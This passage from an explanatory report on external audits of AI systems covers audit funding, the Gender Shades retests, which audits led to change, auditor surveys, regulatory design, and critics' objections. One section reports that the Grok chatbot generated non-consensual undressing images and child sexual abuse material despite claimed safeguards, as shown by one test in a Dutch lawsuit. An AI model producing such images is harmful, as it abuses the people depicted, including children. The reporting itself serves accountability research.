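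The two programmes largely complement each other. An investigation like ProPublica's needs both a reporter and data work, and few newsrooms can pay for the data work on their own. The new Pulitzer fellows were due to join the previous group at Mozilla's festival in Barcelona in October 2026.

### Whether to rely on foundations

The best argument for foundation money is that other sources are worse suited to funding audits. A foundation can support an auditor even when every company would prefer that the work stop. A company that pays for an audit has a say in its terms. Customers won't pay, because the people harmed by a bad screening tool aren't the ones who bought it. Some governments do pay, but they also buy and use the systems that need auditing.

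The Mozilla Foundation has a potential conflict of interest, however. Google's payments to be the default search engine in Firefox have long provided most of Mozilla's income. Mozilla still audited YouTube, which Google owns, and its summary was if anything too harsh, so there is no sign that the payments stopped it from criticising Google. But the wider organisation's dependence on Google leaves the foundation in a weaker position than it appears, because Google could hurt it financially without mentioning an audit.

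The more immediate danger is that a foundation can decide to withdraw its support. Nobody outside the Mozilla Foundation had a vote on closing its advocacy division, and auditors who had planned around its support could not appeal. A platform that opposes an audit may not need to sue anyone if it can wait for the grant to run out. When several foundations share the cost, as MacArthur, Ford, Omidyar Network and others do for the Pulitzer Center's network, it does less damage if one funder leaves.

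The effect of a grant ending depends on what it funded. A method or dataset keeps most of its value if it is public, and Mozilla requires its fellows to release code and non-confidential work under open licences. The database of audit tools is also public. A scraper, however, soon breaks without upkeep, and an open licence allows others to repair it but does not ensure that anyone will.

Short grants therefore suit research, training and single investigations better than software that needs constant repair. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a maintenance plan for every new tool, perhaps including hosting by an organisation such as the Linux Foundation, which already hosts AI Fairness 360. They also want legislators to set aside money for the tools when they require audits. One journalist they interviewed suggested the cheaper step of putting an expiry date on each tool, so that nobody relies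 on it after its makers run out of money.

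## Whether audits change what companies do

Foundations pay for audits hoping that companies will fix what the auditors find. Researchers seldom check whether this happens, because doing so means retesting the same products months later. The main exception is Gender Shades, the 2018 audit in which three companies' programs mislabelled the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men.

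### Retesting the companies in Gender Shades

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three companies' programs again in August 2018. They also tested programs from Amazon and a small company called Kairos, neither of which was in the first audit.

| Company | In the first audit? | Errors on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, August 2018 | Errors on everyone, August 2018 |
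|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

By then the three original companies had all released new versions that made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so none of them had to give up overall accuracy to get fairer results.

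The way Buolamwini and Gebru released their results probably helped. They sent the companies the paper on December 19, 2017, with the company names removed, and *The New York Times* reported the results with the names on February 9, 2018. Security researchers follow much the same routine when they find a flaw in software. IBM released a new version 66 days after the first notice, while Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. Naming three competitors together also gave each a reason to worry that another would fix the problem first.

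The table doesn't establish that naming a company makes it improve, because nobody ran this test on Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they may have improved as well. There is a limit to how much Amazon, at least, could have improved. IBM improved least of the original three companies, by 17.7 points. To match that, Amazon would have had to start with an error rate of about 49% on darker-skinned women, which is no better than guessing at random. Kairos would have had to start at 40%, worse than any of the original three.

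Even if the named companies did improve more, something besides the naming could explain it. Buolamwini and Gebru chose the three named companies partly for their market share. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon after news that police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, which makes it a poor example of a company unaffected by the audit. With only five companies, ordinary differences in when each one releases updates could also strongly affect the comparison.

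The companies' own statements are better evidence. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions. They may have already planned some of the work, but the speed of the updates and the size of the gains make it hard to believe the audit had no effect.

The retest also showed that a claim by IBM was misleading. IBM had repeated the audit itself and reported an error rate of 3.5% on darker-skinned women, but Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99% confidence, so a customer who used every answer would have got an error rate much closer to 17%. Raji and Buolamwini's own method also slightly understates errors, since it ignores any face that a program failed to detect.

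### Which audits had consequences

Hardly any other audit has had a follow-up like this. Birhane and colleagues searched public documents for signs of the other audits' effects. The search covered their 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and work by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultancies.

Birhane and colleagues read academic audits of products and models and found that the researchers rarely said what they wanted the company to do, and that most of the audits had no clear effect. Word counts are consistent with this, since only 14% of the abstracts mention "accountability", while about a third mention some form of "bias". Counting words is a crude test, though, because researchers can demand that a company fix its product without using the word "accountability".

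Journalists' audits had the most effect. An investigation of the algorithm that allocated donated livers in the United States found that it favoured rich, urban patients, and the authorities abandoned the algorithm. Other reporting contributed to a Justice Department settlement that required Facebook to stop using one of its tools for targeting housing adverts. Campaign groups often got results through the courts. In Idaho, for example, the ACLU won an injunction against cuts that an algorithm had made to the benefits of people with developmental disabilities.

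A British case suggests why some audits achieve more than others. The legal campaign group Foxglove challenged software that the Home Office used to sort visa applications, partly by nationality. Foxglove objected to the sorting itself, so it did not need to measure an error rate, and its only demand was that the Home Office stop. The Home Office agreed to drop the tool in August 2020, before a court had ruled on it.

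The other case is HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants in recorded interviews. It hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit its product and decided what the audit would cover. According to *Outsider Oversight*, ORCAA reviewed the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently test its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the results had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. HireVue later promised to stop analysing applicants' faces, but only after a privacy group had complained to the Federal Trade Commission. The complaint therefore probably mattered more than the audit.

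Birhane and colleagues think audits do better when they name a target and make a specific demand, and when the auditor works on behalf of the people harmed. Successful auditors also put effort into finding the harm and campaigning afterwards, whereas academics concentrate on the measurement in between. Whether the audit took place before or after the product's launch seemed to matter less.

These conclusions are plausible, but the comparison behind them is uneven. Birhane and colleagues collected academic papers systematically, while for journalism they looked at ProPublica and The Markup, two of the most prominent newsrooms in the field. A fair comparison would include the many newspaper investigations that nobody acted on. Birhane and colleagues also acknowledge that academic work may take years to have an effect.

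Public records are a weak guide to impact for other reasons. When a company quietly fixes a fault that a consultant found, outsiders may never hear about it. Accounts of auditors' victories often come from the auditors. Foxglove's website credits the group with stopping the algorithm that set English pupils' A-level grades in 2020, but thousands of pupils were protesting at the time, and the government might have given way without a legal threat. Even reports of official penalties need checking. Birhane and colleagues list a £17 million British fine against the face recognition company Clearview AI, but the regulator first proposed that amount and later reduced it to about £7.5 million.

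### Grok in a Dutch court

A case from 2026 has most of the features that Birhane and colleagues recommend. In late 2025 and early 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress real people in photographs, including children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued over an earlier report.

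Grok's developer, xAI, told the court that it had tightened its safeguards in January. Its lawyers said that Grok could no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that only paying subscribers could now generate images, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026).

PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* describes how Offlimits, a Dutch non-profit that fights online sexual abuse, tested Grok by giving it a photograph of a real person and asking for a slow-motion video of a man stripping. Grok produced the video without checking whether the person had consented, and the companies did not dispute this in court.

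One successful attempt showed that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. The failure rate mattered for xAI's other argument, that no company can prevent all abuse of its tools and that it should not be punished for what malicious users do. That argument would have been much stronger if one request in a thousand had worked than if half had.

The single test was still enough for the Amsterdam District Court, which on March 26, 2026, banned Grok from undressing people who live in the Netherlands without their explicit consent and from producing child sexual abuse material there. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law, reports that the court found reason to doubt that the companies' measures worked. X may not offer the feature on its platform while Grok can still produce such images. Jahangir (2026), in *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse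 Content*, calls the ruling the first binding injunction of its kind from a European court.

The penalty for breaking the order is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, so it stops growing after 100 days of noncompliance. Offlimits argues that the ban applies worldwide because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. That would follow if xAI had no other way to comply, but xAI could start checking, and a Dutch court has limited power outside the Netherlands.

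Offlimits sued because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, and the European Commission was indeed still investigating in December 2026. The Digital Services Act also required X to assess its own risks, but those assessments provided less useful evidence than an outsider had produced with one photograph. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports considered Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

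It is less clear how much the ruling changed the product. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports an investigation that found explicit images still on the platform in June. Some could have been old images that nobody had removed, so the finding does not prove that Grok was still making them. Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026) reports that in November two American state attorneys general sued several of Elon Musk's companies over Grok's images. The most useful next step would be to repeat the Offlimits test regularly with many photographs and wordings, and publish how often it succeeds.

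### What auditors say about the companies

Much of what happens after an audit never reaches a court or a newspaper. For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people in the field, 56 of whom had worked on an audit, and interviewed ten of its leading figures.

Four in five of the auditors had recommended at least one change that the company did not make. An auditor needed only one refusal in a long career to be counted, so this figure is not the share of recommendations that companies ignore. The auditors' lack of power is more informative. Of the 43 who answered a question about what they needed, most could not get a deadline for fixing problems, and 23 could not require changes before a product's launch.

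Among all respondents, 89% agreed that companies do nothing about ethical problems in AI unless they face public pressure, but most audits create no such pressure. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their work, seven supplied some documentation and only four supplied any results. Several cited confidentiality agreements. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, said she could not insist on publication because clients would otherwise not hire her.

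Several interviewees also said that company lawyers discourage audits, because a firm that knows its model discriminates may be in more legal trouble than one that never checked. A law that requires audits removes the advantage of not checking, which may be why respondents made such laws their top priority.

Most respondents had never audited an AI system, and 90 of the 152 were in the United States, so the survey is better evidence of what people in the field want than of how companies behave in general. The research on this question also comes from a small group of people. Raji co-wrote this survey, *Actionable Auditing*, *Outsider Oversight* and the study by Birhane and colleagues, and Buolamwini helped measure the effect of her own audit. More researchers with no stake in auditing should study whether it works, though the overlap is no reason to doubt the error rates, which anyone with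 the portraits could have checked at the time.

### Designing a better system

If private audits give auditors so little power, the obvious remedy is to change the rules they work under. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji and three co-authors, compares 13 audit systems from other fields, including company accounts, organic food and nursing homes, and reviews research on what makes such systems effective.

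| Part of the system | Proposal for AI | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | A national system for reporting harm, to help decide what to audit | Complaints about nursing homes predicted later inspection results, but poorer areas tend to under-report street problems |
| Choosing and paying auditors | A regulator or accrediting body chooses them, or a central fund pays | Drivers favour lenient vehicle inspectors, and inspectors lose customers by being strict |
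| Access | Vetted auditors run tests through a controlled interface | All 13 systems give auditors some confidential information |
| Accreditation | Training, standards and accreditation, open to journalists and campaign groups | Training made food inspectors more accurate and consistent, but results for licensing are mixed |
| After the audit | A register of results, and repeat audits | Publishing food inspections improved compliance in one study, but others found no benefit |

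The best evidence comes from a two-year randomised trial with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central fund, rather than the plants, paid them. The more accurate audits led the plants to cut their pollution. However, the trial also assigned auditors to plants at random and had other people recheck some of their readings, so payment may not explain the whole effect.

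This evidence counts against laws such as New York City's Local Law 144, which lets employers choose and pay their auditors. It applies less directly to AI, because a chimney's emissions have an agreed unit and legal limit, while auditors still disagree about how to measure fairness. But clients who choose their auditors can drop a strict one whatever the audit covers.

Accreditation is more controversial. *Outsider Oversight* concludes that research strongly supports it, while 75 of the people surveyed by Costanza-Chock and colleagues ranked it last among possible regulations. They had reason to worry, since accreditation can become a formality, and an accrediting body could exclude newsrooms and campaign groups, whose audits have had some of the clearest effects. A reasonable compromise would require accreditation for access to a company's confidential material but not for testing a public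 product and publishing the answers.

Auditors also need protection after they publish. *Outsider Oversight* suggests professional standards that spell out when an auditor is liable, such as for selling a company's secrets to a competitor. An auditor who followed these standards would have a better defence against retaliation.

The proposed register would make summaries of all audits available, at least to people with a good reason to see them. This would stop a company from commissioning three audits and disclosing only the one it liked. The paper also cites a rule for American accounting firms, under which the regulator keeps some faults in a firm's work private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. A similar rule for AI could press companies to fix faults to avoid publicity, but people already harmed by a fault might never learn of it.

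### The critics' case

Some critics think better rules would not be enough. The most familiar of their three main objections is audit washing, in which a company uses a weak or narrow audit to claim that its product is safe or fair. The hiring company HireVue is one example. Pymetrics, another hiring company, took part in a "cooperative audit" that let it help decide what the auditors would ask.

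*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) argues that traditional audit firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital are shaping the new algorithmic auditing industry. Such an industry will tend to sell the reassurance that its clients usually want.

Defenders reply that the problem is who controls the audit, so a register and independent selection would solve much of it. Those measures would have helped with HireVue but done less about Clearview, which said it was "100% accurate" across all demographic groups according to a method devised by the ACLU, one of the best-known critics of face recognition. Clearview was facing legal action at the time over how it had collected its images of faces. No auditor can prevent a company from boasting about a test it passes to distract from another question, but the auditor can at least state plainly what the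 test leaves out.

A second objection is that audits measure too little. Gender Shades covered only one task. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms on another, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Progress on one task is therefore weak evidence of progress on another. Trying to fix the bias an audit finds can also cause harm. IBM built a more varied collection of faces by taking photographs from the website Flickr, whose users had never agreed to help train face recognition.

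Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) argue in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that a model can pass its tests and still fail when a company connects it to other software, much as faults in how parts of the Boeing 737 MAX worked together contributed to two crashes. They screened 4,259 search results and found only 58 documents on audits that looked at these connections.

The argument for narrow audits is that they get results. A company can dispute a broad complaint about its culture for years, but an error rate of 34.7% is hard to argue with. Critics have not yet shown that broader audits do better, since about two-thirds of the documents that Davis and colleagues found, in a search that ended in 2024, propose or describe a method without applying an existing one. For now it makes sense to keep individual audits narrow and do more of them, including some that test whole products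 in the settings where people use them.

The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that an auditor who tests whether a system treats people equally can imply that the system would be acceptable if it did. A face recognition program that works equally well on everyone is also a more effective surveillance tool, and the darker-skinned women it used to misidentify may not welcome the improvement if the police are the customer.

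Audits sometimes help to get a system withdrawn. Campaigners and politicians cited Gender Shades when they called for limits on face recognition, and several American cities banned or restricted it. In June 2020 IBM left the market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to police until there was a federal law. Nationwide protests over racial justice were the immediate cause, so the audit was only partly responsible. But it had given opponents of the technology a concrete fault to cite, including some who wanted a ban rather than a better product.

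Birhane and colleagues concede that audits cannot address every concern about AI, such as the chilling effect of surveillance or the concentration of corporate power. Those concerns call for moral and legal arguments, which an auditor can still support by choosing the right standard to judge a system against. Foxglove, for example, argued that the Home Office should not sort visa applicants by nationality at all, rather than asking it to make its software equally accurate for every nationality.
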